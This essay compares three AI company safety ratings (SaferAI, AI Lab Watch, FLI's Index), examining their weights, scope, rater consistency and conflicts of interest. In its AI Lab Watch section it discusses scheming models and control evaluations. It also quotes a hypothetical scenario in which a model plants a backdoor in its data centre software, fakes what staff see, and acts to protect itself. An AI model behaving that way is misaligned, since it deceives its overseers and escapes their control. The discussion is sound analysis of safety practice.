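Anthropic's first place depends on how SaferAI weights its dimensions, whereas in FLI's Index it would have ranked first in December 2025 under any choice of domain weights. OpenAI scores higher on identification and analysis, but Anthropic stays ahead because it leads by 14 points on governance. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. Lower in the ranking, six companies from Meta to NVIDIA are within five points of each other.

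These scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 revision of its ratings, which its website now calls a "Tracker". Anthropic's 34% is particularly out of date, because Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from May 2025. Anthropic has since released five more versions, from 3.0 in February to 3.4 on 8 July. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can compare a company's scores across versions of its framework.

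The peer ceiling in the bottom row is the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. On governance, it would need G42's management risk committee, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's protections for staff who report breaches, and NVIDIA's safety drills. Stelling and colleagues take the ceiling of 51%, nearly three times the median, as a sign that stronger promises are feasible.

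That argument is persuasive for any one promise, but less so for all of them together. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five with the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also tends to favor scores where the graders were generous, so 51% is probably a little too high even as a measure of what companies have promised.

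The gap between the median and the ceiling is 55 points for governance, 33 for treatment, 31 for identification and only 11 for analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that most AI companies are weak on governance because they haven't adopted the risk committees and internal audits that banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago. In risk analysis even the best provisions are poor, perhaps because nobody has yet invented good ones.

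### Does a low score mean danger or a young field?

A score of 100% in SaferAI's ratings is deliberately aspirational, and Stelling and colleagues don't claim that any AI company could reach it today. They chose this standard because investors and regulators may expect AI companies to provide the same assurance as other dangerous industries. Those industries improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can safely do the same if one accident could be irreversible.

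Every company scores in the bottom third of the scale because the benchmark is so demanding. If SaferAI measured companies against the peer ceiling instead, Anthropic would get about 67% and the median company about 35%. The ranking would be the same, but the headlines would be much more favorable. A company's score alone is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

For risk analysis, the young-field explanation is mostly right. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that, without rigorous quantitative methods, what good risk modelling for AI should look like remains an open question. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos co-wrote both this paper and the ratings paper. SaferAI therefore marks companies down for not doing risk modelling that its own researchers say nobody knows how to do well.

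The same goes for loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people can no longer correct them. The median score for measures against it is 6%. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

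But companies could raise many of the zero scores without new science. Seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit of AI risk. All twelve score zero on promising outside evaluators that they can write their reports without interference, though any company could make that promise now. Almost all score zero on searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI included a dedicated workstream for this in an early version of its framework and later dropped it, so the immaturity of the field doesn't explain that omission.

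Because the field is young, the low scores for risk analysis are a poor reason to blame one company more than another. The scores still justify worrying about all the companies, because if nobody can yet estimate the chance that a model causes a disaster, the companies building such models can't show that the chance is small.

A low total is also less worrying at a company whose models can do less damage, but SaferAI doesn't adjust for how capable a company's models are. Some companies also disagree with SaferAI about which risks belong in a framework. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular areas of use and don't focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere explicitly leaves out self-replicating AI because it considers the evidence immature, so its 8% score partly reflects a disagreement about which risks to cover.

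### Why SaferAI reads only frameworks

SaferAI counted all public documents in 2024 but now counts only frameworks. Besides the worry about one-off experiments, Stelling and colleagues give two reasons why the narrower scope is fairer. Some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour large companies. System cards also vary so much in detail, even between models from the same company, that graders would struggle to score them consistently.

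SaferAI's ratings leave out tests and research, which are often better evidence than promises. A company that has tested whether its last five models help with bioweapons has shown that it is able and willing to run the test, which a promise alone doesn't show. SaferAI also has an easier way to guard against one-off experiments than ignoring system cards altogether. It could give credit for a practice once it has appeared in several cards in a row. Stelling and colleagues reply that they accepted a narrower scope in exchange for rigour, and that ratings with a wider scope complement theirs.

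Rating only the frameworks still gives some advantage to companies that write more. Amazon describes its security measures in nearly three pages, with details such as the encryption standards it uses, and has the best score for them, 74%. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and got zero. Amazon may well have better security, but the scores mainly reflect how much detail each company gave.

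SaferAI may even have to judge which document to treat as a developer's framework. Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, but SaferAI scored the older Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

### Who checks the scores

One researcher gave the first scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. For each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for twelve companies), SaferAI published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words.

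In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven broad criteria, such as robustness. They warned that graders might be inconsistent, that few people might be qualified to grade, and that their rubric treated the criteria as equally important when they probably weren't. SaferAI's narrower criteria and explicit weights help with these problems, and readers can dispute a 25% score tied to a quoted sentence much more easily than a C for robustness.

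Still, the review is weaker than independent grading. The reviewers checked a colleague's existing scores, which tends to pull people towards agreement. Revising until few disagreements remain also removes the evidence of how many there were at first. The process can't produce a figure for inter-rater agreement, because no two people scored the same passage separately.

The paper also contains inconsistencies. Stelling and colleagues name OpenAI as the leader in risk analysis in one place, with 28%, and Meta in another, with 30%. They give G42's governance score as 38% in the results and 42% in the discussion. In the appendix, Anthropic's total is 35% and the peer ceiling is 52%. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but they are at least as large as a one-point gap, so Anthropic and OpenAI are best treated as level, as are Meta and Google DeepMind.

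G42's third place deserves more suspicion, since SaferAI helped write the framework it scored. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but when they describe the scoring, they don't say whether anyone who had advised G42 took part. G42's rank also depends on its governance score, without which its average would put it fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

G42 gets 90% for external audit, one of the governance criteria, because it promises yearly outside audits of whether it complies with its framework. That score looks generous. Anthropic makes a similar promise of roughly yearly outside reviews but gets 75%, because it limits them to whether it followed its procedures. On internal audit, Stelling and colleagues hold the same limit against G42, noting that checking compliance is different from checking whether safeguards work. If they had been as strict about external audit,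 G42 would have scored lower. But it would need to lose more than 12 points on governance to fall behind Meta, and one criterion is unlikely to account for that.

SaferAI's ideas about good risk management went into both the criteria and G42's framework, so the framework ought to score well even if the graders didn't favour G42. Other companies could get the same advantage by hiring SaferAI or by consulting the criteria as they write their next framework. The simplest remedy would be for someone outside SaferAI to score G42 again from the published passages.

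SaferAI has a looser tie to Google DeepMind. Its website lists a July 2026 paper co-written by Papadatos, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Reviewing a company's safety case is much closer to a rater's ordinary work than drafting its policy. The ratings also show no sign of favouritism, since Google DeepMind placed fifth and had the third-lowest governance score of the twelve.

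## AI Lab Watch: one researcher's weighted list of what companies should do

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions he thought would reduce extreme risks from AI, grouped them into seven categories, and used public information to judge how far each company had carried them out. He counted the tests companies run and the research they publish, both of which SaferAI's ratings leave out. He also kept a list of the companies' promises, but he explained in an AI Lab Watch post that it had no connection to the scorecard.

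He published the last version of the scorecard in May 2025. Its scores date from 13 July 2025, so they don't show what the companies do today.

### The seven categories

Risk assessment has the largest weight, 27%. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to test whether their models have dangerous capabilities, or how close they are to having them. He also wanted companies to run uplift experiments and prepare to check that models will behave well when the stakes are high.

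Scheming risk prevention accounts for 21% of the weight. A model schemes if it pretends to have the aims its developers want while undermining their safety measures to gain power. According to AI Lab Watch, today's AIs show signs that more capable ones would sometimes do this. A company that can't reliably prevent scheming should prepare to catch some of the models that scheme and to safely use models that might be scheming, especially inside the company.

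In AI Lab Watch's October 2024 essay *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman recommends that companies prepare for scheming models by running control evaluations. In a control evaluation, the company assumes that its model is scheming and works out whether its monitoring and other precautions would still hold. It doesn't need to know the model's actual goals, which helps because direct tests for scheming are unreliable. If the company catches a model scheming, it should tell everyone, then either pause deployment or both disable risky uses and check suspicious outputs more readily.

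Boosting safety research is worth 14%. Companies earn credit for doing research on extreme risks, publishing it so that competitors can use it, and giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models.

Misuse prevention, worth 12%, covers models that customers reach through an API, a connection to the company's own servers. Once such models could enable a catastrophe, the company should be ready to stop customers from using them to cause one.

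Preparing for extreme security is also worth 12%. By the time AI greatly speeds up research, companies should be able to protect their code and the files that hold their trained models from the most capable state hackers. Stein-Perlman asks companies to be able to introduce this level of security quickly, for example within three months, rather than to have it now. He suggests reasonable upper limits of $10 billion to set it up, another $10 billion a year and a 75% slowdown in research.

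Sharing risk information, worth 8%, covers what companies disclose about incidents, risks and their models' capabilities. He didn't want companies to publish everything, because some research mainly helps others build more capable models.

Planning gets the remaining 6%. Companies should plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and for safety being hard to achieve. The essay's example of a bad plan is to solve AI safety and then hand control to some democratic process. Stein-Perlman objects that solving safety will probably take years after superintelligence becomes possible, and someone else is likely to build it unsafely in the meantime.

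### How Anthropic got 27%

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
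| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Anthropic's total is the weighted average of its seven category scores:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 27.5

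The site rounds this to 27%. It also rounds its category scores, so a reader who repeats the sum for another company may be off by a fraction of a point.

Anthropic earned 11.9 points for risk assessment and 9.5 for safety research. These two categories make up 41% of the weight but 78% of Anthropic's total. In the other five, Anthropic earned about 6 of the 59 points available and led in two of them.

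Meta and xAI got almost nothing for risk assessment. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) that Meta wouldn't disclose what its tests involved and that xAI didn't test for dangerous capabilities at all. The website was a companion to the scorecard, and in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* he called it approximately the only analysis of such tests he knew of. He wasn't satisfied with the leaders either, as the title of AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* shows.

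### The view of risk behind the weights

AI Lab Watch gives two grounds for its weights: how important something currently is for safety, and how much signal the criteria carry, which presumably means how much they reveal about what a company is really doing. Both grounds are sensible, but Stein-Perlman merged them into one number, so a reader can't tell which one explains a particular weight. For example, he may have given planning only 6% because he thought it mattered less than testing, or because outsiders can't easily tell a serious plan from a hopeful one.

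Stein-Perlman suspects that a large part of the danger comes from companies using AI internally to develop better AI, since a model doing that work needs access to computing power and to the files of other models. In the essay, he quotes a scenario in which a capable model slips a backdoor into the software that runs its data centre. The model takes control of the computers and fakes some of what the staff see. They keep improving it for another month without noticing, until it is powerful enough to take openly aggressive steps to protect its data centres.

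He also worries that someone could steal a model capable of speeding up AI research. The thief would soon have better models of their own, and an American company could then no longer slow down for safety without losing its lead. He thought such AI could plausibly arrive as early as 2027, and that companies would need years to prepare because they may have to rebuild their data centres.

Scheming and extreme security together get a third of the total, which is reasonable for anyone who accepts this account. Anyone who finds it far-fetched will think that third goes to precautions against something that won't happen.

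The same view explains why AI Lab Watch has no category for current harms, which make up a sixth of FLI's grade. A company loses no points for mishandling users' data or failing a suicidal user. Stein-Perlman wasn't even confident that preventing misuse was worthwhile. He wrote in the essay that misuse has "positive second-order effects", presumably because limited harm now could make people take larger dangers seriously.

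Governance has no category either, although FLI gives it a sixth of its grade and SaferAI a quarter. The essay mentions internal governance only in a footnote on less important or more speculative actions. It also does not confidently recommend that responsible companies make it easier for staff to blow the whistle to outsiders. The lack of a governance category makes Anthropic's first place on this scorecard more informative, because its lead in SaferAI's ratings comes largely from its governance score.

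The 21-point weight on scheming is the oddest feature of the scorecard. Google DeepMind scored 8% in this category, Anthropic 3% and everyone else 2%. The highest and lowest scores differ by only 1.3 points of the total, and removing the category would leave the order of the companies unchanged. Its main effect is to lower every company's total, since even Google DeepMind missed more than 19 of the 21 points.

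The 21% weight on scheming looks far too high if weights should reflect how well a category distinguishes companies, because the scores for OpenAI and DeepSeek barely differ. It is easier to defend if weights should reflect importance. If scheming could be catastrophic and no company has prepared for it, a scorecard that gave it little weight would make the whole industry look better than it should. The weight makes much more sense for someone who wants to know how far companies are from being safe than for someone choosing between them.

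### What readers objected to in 2024

The first version of AI Lab Watch went online on 30 April 2024, five months before SaferAI's first ratings. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the project as unfunded and unaffiliated, and asked for help finding an institution to host it. He had hoped to attract public attention but realised weeks before the launch that he wouldn't, so he published mainly to get feedback. He told one reader that a version for the public would focus less on existential risk, have a credible organisation behind it and use recognised experts as scorers. He expected somebody else to build one soon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), published that December, fitted most of his description.

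He got plenty of feedback, much of it from a commenter called Dan H, whose organisation, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Dan H complained that the deployment category penalised companies for letting anyone download their models, which he didn't think was clearly bad at the time.

Another reader, who had commented on a draft, at first disagreed but then decided that Dan H had found a bug. In principle, a company could justify an open release with a good enough risk assessment. But other criteria in the same category required safeguards such as checking customers' identities, which a company can't do once people run the model on their own computers. Stein-Perlman acknowledged the flaw but doubted that fixing it would change any company's score. As written, the 2025 misuse category avoids the problem because it covers only API access and models capable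 of catastrophic harm, but Meta, which had released its main models for download, still got zero.

Dan H also thought the site focused too heavily on AI escaping human control to be presented as a comprehensive safety tracker. Stein-Perlman kept the focus, and he openly states his fear of existential catastrophe on the 2025 front page. That seems a fair answer, because a rating needs some theory of what could go wrong, and readers can allow for a theory they know about.

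Some other complaints were about how the points added up. The 2024 version gave companies points for having someone work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check. Dan H suspected that the same work was earning points in three categories. If so, it counted for more than any single weight listed on the site. He also noticed that companies got governance points for their whistleblower policies and for avoiding non-disparagement agreements, but none for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, both of which SaferAI treats as basic.

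The site put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead because of what they were doing, but a commenter called Linch argued, more fundamentally, that their position in the industry gave them bad incentives. A company that depends on AI for its survival has more reason to cut corners than one with many other sources of revenue. Google DeepMind's staff, for instance, hold shares in Alphabet, whose value at that time depended mostly on other businesses.

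Linch's objection applies to all three ratings to some extent. If a company behaved well when safety required little sacrifice, its incentives may be a better guide than its record to what it will do when safety requires a lot. But incentives are hard to score. Google depends less on AI than Anthropic does, for example, but has far more money to spend on a race. A rater who tried to score incentives would be relying on a theory of corporate behaviour even more contestable than Stein-Perlman's theory of risk.

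Stein-Perlman was cautious about crediting intentions, as an argument over a promise by OpenAI shows. Dan H wanted the site to recognise that OpenAI had set aside 20% of its computing power for its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI had promised only 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Since companies' use of computing power was growing exponentially, that could be very little by 2027. Dan H answered that OpenAI staff outside the team complained about how much computing power the team had. Another reader later asked whether OpenAI's score for its alignment programme should fall to zero, because the team no longer existed.

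Anthropic scored 48% in spring 2024 and 27% in July 2025. Stein-Perlman rewrote the scorecard's content from scratch between the two scores, so the drop isn't evidence that Anthropic became less careful.

### The dispute over the percentages

The 2025 version drew a more basic complaint. Stein-Perlman had admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many, in that case. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute then available. He added that they conveyed real information, and that he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing it. The front page of AI Lab Watch has a similar disclaimer: "I endorse the words more than the numbers".

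Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's practices but called it silly to give scores "based on guesswork". When other readers disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered.

A score of 100% meant doing everything on the list, but lower scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI's 37% for boosting safety research was the result of many small judgements about particular items and their weights. It doesn't mean that OpenAI did 37% of the research it should have done, or removed 37% of some risk. A different person with the same evidence could easily have arrived at 30% or 45%.

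The commenter habryka, who had helped design the site, made a more modest case for the numbers. He saw them as a guide to a huge amount of prose, because they show where companies differ most and where scores are unusually high or low. This is the best argument for them. A reader who sees 68% next to 0% for safety research knows to click on those cells for the reasons.

But it doesn't justify the single total at the top of each column, which has no accompanying text and is the figure people are most likely to repeat. Readers may also take first place as a sign that a company is safe. One commenter warned about this in 2024, pointing out that a company could come first and still cause a catastrophe. Stein-Perlman could have dropped the totals and kept the category scores without losing much of the information he wanted to convey.

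### The case for and against a single author

A researcher who scores every company himself can at least hold them all to the same standard. Comparing seven companies side by side, he is less likely than FLI's panel to criticise only one of them for military work that several were doing. Readers can also work out his priorities more easily than those of a panel whose members each choose their own weights in private. Stein-Perlman published his weights, and in 2024, when a reader wanted to try different ones, he made a spreadsheet that people could copy and change.

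But nobody scored the companies independently of him, so there is no way to calculate inter-rater agreement or to tell his considered judgements from his slips. Readers acted as informal reviewers and found real errors, but only after he had published.

The companies gave Stein-Perlman little help. Before publishing *Questions for labs* (2024), he sent questions to several of them and waited a week. He could not reach Microsoft. Hatfield-Dodds sent corrections and clarified some of Anthropic's policies, and Stein-Perlman then raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48%. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then.

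The change was small and may have been fully deserved. But employees are more likely to report errors that lower their company's score than errors that raise it. If only one company's staff write in, its score will tend to rise relative to the others. FLI's survey carries a similar risk, but five companies answered it in 2026.

The project also depended on one person's time. Stein-Perlman intended to keep the site up to date, but said at the launch that feedback would help him decide whether to keep spending most of his time on it. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, about two months after the July scores. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory page for his newsletter, lists no issue after that September's, which was on companies' policy advocacy. The weights are now out of date too, because he based them on what was important for safety at the time. In 2024 he wrote that companies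 didn't yet need extreme security but might by 2027, so a scorecard written now would probably have to give security more than 12%.

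## Google DeepMind and Meta: why their order changes between ratings

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind almost the same score but gave Meta very different scores. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 21%, while AI Lab Watch scored them at 21% and 5%. Like AI Lab Watch, FLI's Index has put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta in each of its last three editions.

SaferAI's own scores have changed too. In July 2025, TIME reported that SaferAI scored Meta at 22% and Google DeepMind at 20%. In SaferAI's first edition, in October 2024, Meta scored only 14%. Google DeepMind must have scored above 20% then, because its score fell between the two editions.

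| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | above 20% | 14% |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 20% | 22% |
| SaferAI, paper by Stelling and colleagues | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | C (2.08) | D (1.10) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind needs little explanation, since some figures in SaferAI's paper vary by more than that from one page to another. SaferAI's nearly equal scores for the two companies are harder to explain, because two other raters put one of them far ahead.

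### The precedent of sustainability ratings

Investors have long faced similar disagreement between ratings of companies' environmental and social records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

They then sorted all the agencies' indicators into a common list of categories, which let them split the disagreement into scope, measurement and weight. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

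In the statistical breakdown, differences in weight explained only a small share of the disagreement. Their importance is easy to overestimate because weights are the easiest part of a rating to argue about, and anyone who dislikes them can change them in a spreadsheet. Three ratings of a handful of AI companies are too little data to repeat that breakdown, but we can try each of the three explanations on a single pair of companies.

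### What SaferAI and Google DeepMind say

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. They consider Meta's framework more explicit about how disasters could happen and what Meta will monitor after releasing a model. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network and steals the company's most valuable information without human help, for much less than it would cost to hire criminals. Meta also names reliably solving professional-level hacking challenges as an ability that would make this possible. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies.

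Google DeepMind, by contrast, relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Campos similarly told TIME that Google does some good safety research but scored comparatively low because it makes few solid commitments in its policies. He also called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". That complaint is about conduct, so it shouldn't have affected a score for written policies.

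A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that SaferAI's and FLI's reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true of SaferAI, which leaves out research on purpose. But it doesn't answer Campos, because doing excellent research doesn't stop a company from making firm promises. The reply is also weaker against FLI, which counts research and still gave Google DeepMind a C- that month.

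SaferAI's explanation only partly fits its own scores. The phrase about updating "if deemed necessary" comes from a passage on checking whether safeguards still work, a criterion on which Google DeepMind outscored Meta.

| Criterion in SaferAI's paper | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Defines its risk tolerance at least in words | 75% | 10% |
| Sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, at least in words | 50% | 25% |
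| Commits to telling the public about risks | 50% | 25% |
| Monitors whether safeguards still work | 50% | 75% |
| Tracks outside changes that affect risk | 25% | 50% |
| Justifies why its safeguards keep risk acceptable | 25% | 50% |

Google DeepMind lost more points for leaving things undefined than for writing "may". Its vague risk tolerance lowered its total score by 1.5 points relative to Meta's. On the commitment to halt development, Meta got 50% and Google DeepMind at most 25%, a difference of at least another 0.8 points in the total. Either company could therefore have scored higher than the other by rewriting a few paragraphs.

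### Can different weights explain it?

Google DeepMind led Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so it would rank ahead of Meta however the categories were weighted. The narrowest gap was in misuse prevention, where Google DeepMind scored 4% and Meta 0%.

The same is true of the Index, in which the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a better letter grade than Meta in all six domains in both December 2025 and July 2026. Reweighting the items within a category could in principle change which company leads it, but the leader would have to change in several categories at once to reverse the total.

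SaferAI's order is much easier to reverse. Meta leads by 1 point on risk identification, 6 on risk analysis and 4 on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by 7 on risk treatment. The sums below use SaferAI's scores for identification, analysis, treatment and governance, in that order.

| Weighting | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as SaferAI has them | (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.3% | (22 + 21 + 27 + 11) / 4 = 20.3% |
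| Without governance | (23 + 27 + 20) / 3 = 23.3% | (22 + 21 + 27) / 3 = 23.3% |
| Without risk analysis | (23 + 20 + 15) / 3 = 19.3% | (22 + 27 + 11) / 3 = 20.0% |
| Risk treatment counts double | (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0% | (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) / 5 = 21.6% |

The two companies tie when governance is excluded, but SaferAI rounds its scores, so either could be slightly ahead. Google DeepMind would rank above Meta if risk treatment counted for more than about 34% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions split the rest equally. That weighting would be reasonable, because risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, which many people would consider more important than how a company describes its governance.

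Reweighting SaferAI's dimensions can change which of two nearly equal frameworks comes first, but it can't explain Google DeepMind's large lead over Meta on AI Lab Watch. Counting only risk treatment would put Google DeepMind 7 points ahead, less than half that lead. The two percentage scales aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to attribute to weights.

### Does it depend on which evidence counts?

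Scope is a better explanation for AI Lab Watch. Multiplying each category's gap by its weight shows where Google DeepMind's lead came from.

| Category | Gap × weight | Points of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 28 × 0.27 | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 28 × 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Planning | 26 × 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 6 × 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Sharing risk information | 13 × 0.08 | 1.0 |
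| Preparing for extreme security | 5 × 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Misuse prevention | 4 × 0.12 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **16.4** |

Risk assessment and research account for 70% of the lead. Both categories reward work that companies have already done, which SaferAI does not credit. A company with thorough testing and a vague policy, as Google DeepMind seems to be, will therefore do much better on AI Lab Watch than in SaferAI's ratings.

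SaferAI's change of method provides a rough test of this explanation. In 2024 it read all public documents, and Google DeepMind came second, well ahead of Meta. In 2025 it read only frameworks, and both OpenAI and Meta overtook Google DeepMind, as one would expect if research and system cards had raised Google DeepMind's earlier score.

The frameworks also changed between the two editions, so this is not a clean test. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, so only the second edition could give it marks for that document. xAI published a draft the same month, and its score rose from 0% to 18%, which suggests how much a first framework can raise a score. OpenAI released a new version of its framework in April. SaferAI's researchers also told TIME that some of the changes in scores came from their method becoming more detailed.

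The narrower scope probably hurt Google DeepMind's rating, but the published scores can't show by how much. SaferAI could have found out by scoring the 2025 documents under both sets of rules. Any rater that changes its method should do this for at least one edition.

If differences in scope fully explained why the order changes, FLI's grades for safety frameworks should also put the two companies about level, as SaferAI does.

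### How two raters read the same framework

FLI's framework grades use SaferAI's indicators, so they cover much the same ground as SaferAI's ratings. OpenAI is a useful third company for comparison.

| Assessment of frameworks | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Index, July 2025 | C | D+ | D+ |
| SaferAI, paper by Stelling and colleagues | 33% | 20% | 21% |
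| Index, December 2025 | C+ (2.55) | C+ (2.45) | D+ (1.62) |
| Index, July 2026 | C+ | C | C- |

In July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's assessment, Google DeepMind and Meta both got a D+ and OpenAI did better. By December, FLI's panel was doing all the scoring. Meta stayed at D+, but Google DeepMind rose to a C+, just below OpenAI. The raters therefore disagreed mainly about Google DeepMind, whose framework SaferAI had rated the weakest of the three.

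Part of the rise could reflect version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company published on 22 September 2025, too late for the July Index. But Stelling and colleagues also scored version 3.0 and still gave the company 20%.

The two groups noticed different things in the revision. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers praised Google DeepMind for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers. They also liked its early-warning tests, which are meant to leave a safety margin before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged the wider coverage too, but they also listed changes that had made the framework weaker:

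- Version 2.0 had two thresholds for hacking, with numerical benchmarks. Version 3.0 has one vaguer definition.
- One of the old thresholds for automated AI research gave the example of doubling the pace of progress seen between 2020 and 2024. The new one refers only to "historical rates".
- The old version named three internal councils involved in safety decisions. The new one mentions an "appropriate governance function".
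- The new version lets Google DeepMind justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose.

Both accounts of version 3.0 are accurate, so the disagreement is about whether broader coverage makes up for vaguer rules. SaferAI has the better case, because a company can add a risk to its list with little effort, while a vague threshold makes it harder to tell when the company must act on any of the listed risks.

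FLI's panel was more convincing about Meta. Meta's framework says it will stop development if a model could "uniquely enable" one of its disaster scenarios. If a rival's model can already do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own isn't unique and carry on. Stelling and colleagues point out this weakness but still give Meta 50% for its commitment to halt, the joint-highest score of the twelve. A clear rule scores well under SaferAI's method even if it would rarely apply. FLI concluded that Meta had set its trigger for safeguards too high.

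The two raters disagree about what Meta's framework contains. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for explaining how Meta decides whether to develop or release a model, but FLI described Meta's procedures for halting development as undefined.

Differences in weighting probably can't explain all of the disagreement, even though FLI's reviewers could also weight the four indicators as they liked. In December, Google DeepMind's framework score from FLI was 0.83 points above Meta's and OpenAI's was 0.93 above, so Google DeepMind was 89% of the way from Meta to OpenAI. On SaferAI's dimension scores, the most favourable weighting for Google DeepMind counts only risk treatment, where Meta has 20%, Google DeepMind 27% and OpenAI 38%. Even with that weighting, Google DeepMind is only 39% of the way. Letters and percentages don't convert exactly, and reviewers may have stressed different details within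 each dimension, but the simplest explanation is that FLI's reviewers judged the same text more generously than SaferAI did.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that a sustainability rating agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories too, which they called a rater effect. FLI's experts may have been similarly influenced by what they knew of Google DeepMind's research when they graded its framework. SaferAI's graders may have had such impressions too, but they had to tie each score to a quotation. Google DeepMind's grade jumped when the panel took over the scoring, which fits this explanation, but the new framework came out in the same period, so the explanation remains a guess.

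By July 2026, the disagreement had narrowed. FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, after both companies had updated their frameworks. Reviewers credited Google DeepMind for tying its thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, and Meta for "strong threat modeling". They still thought Meta's framework was inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

On balance, the evidence favours Google DeepMind over Meta because of its testing and research. The promises in the two companies' safety frameworks are close enough in quality that reasonable graders could put either first. On testing and research, both AI Lab Watch and FLI put Google DeepMind well ahead in 2025. Meta has since run more tests and allowed more outside testing, so the 5% AI Lab Watch gave it may now be too low. FLI still puts Meta behind on risk assessment, with a D+ to Google DeepMind's C+.

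### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Whether Google DeepMind ranks above OpenAI also depends on the rating. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead by 21% to 17%, while SaferAI and the Index put OpenAI ahead. In this case, SaferAI's order would hold under any choice of weights for its four dimensions, because OpenAI leads on all of them, by 10 points on identification, 7 on analysis, 11 on treatment and 24 on governance.

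In the July 2026 Index, Google DeepMind got the same letter grade as OpenAI on risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and a lower grade in the other three domains.

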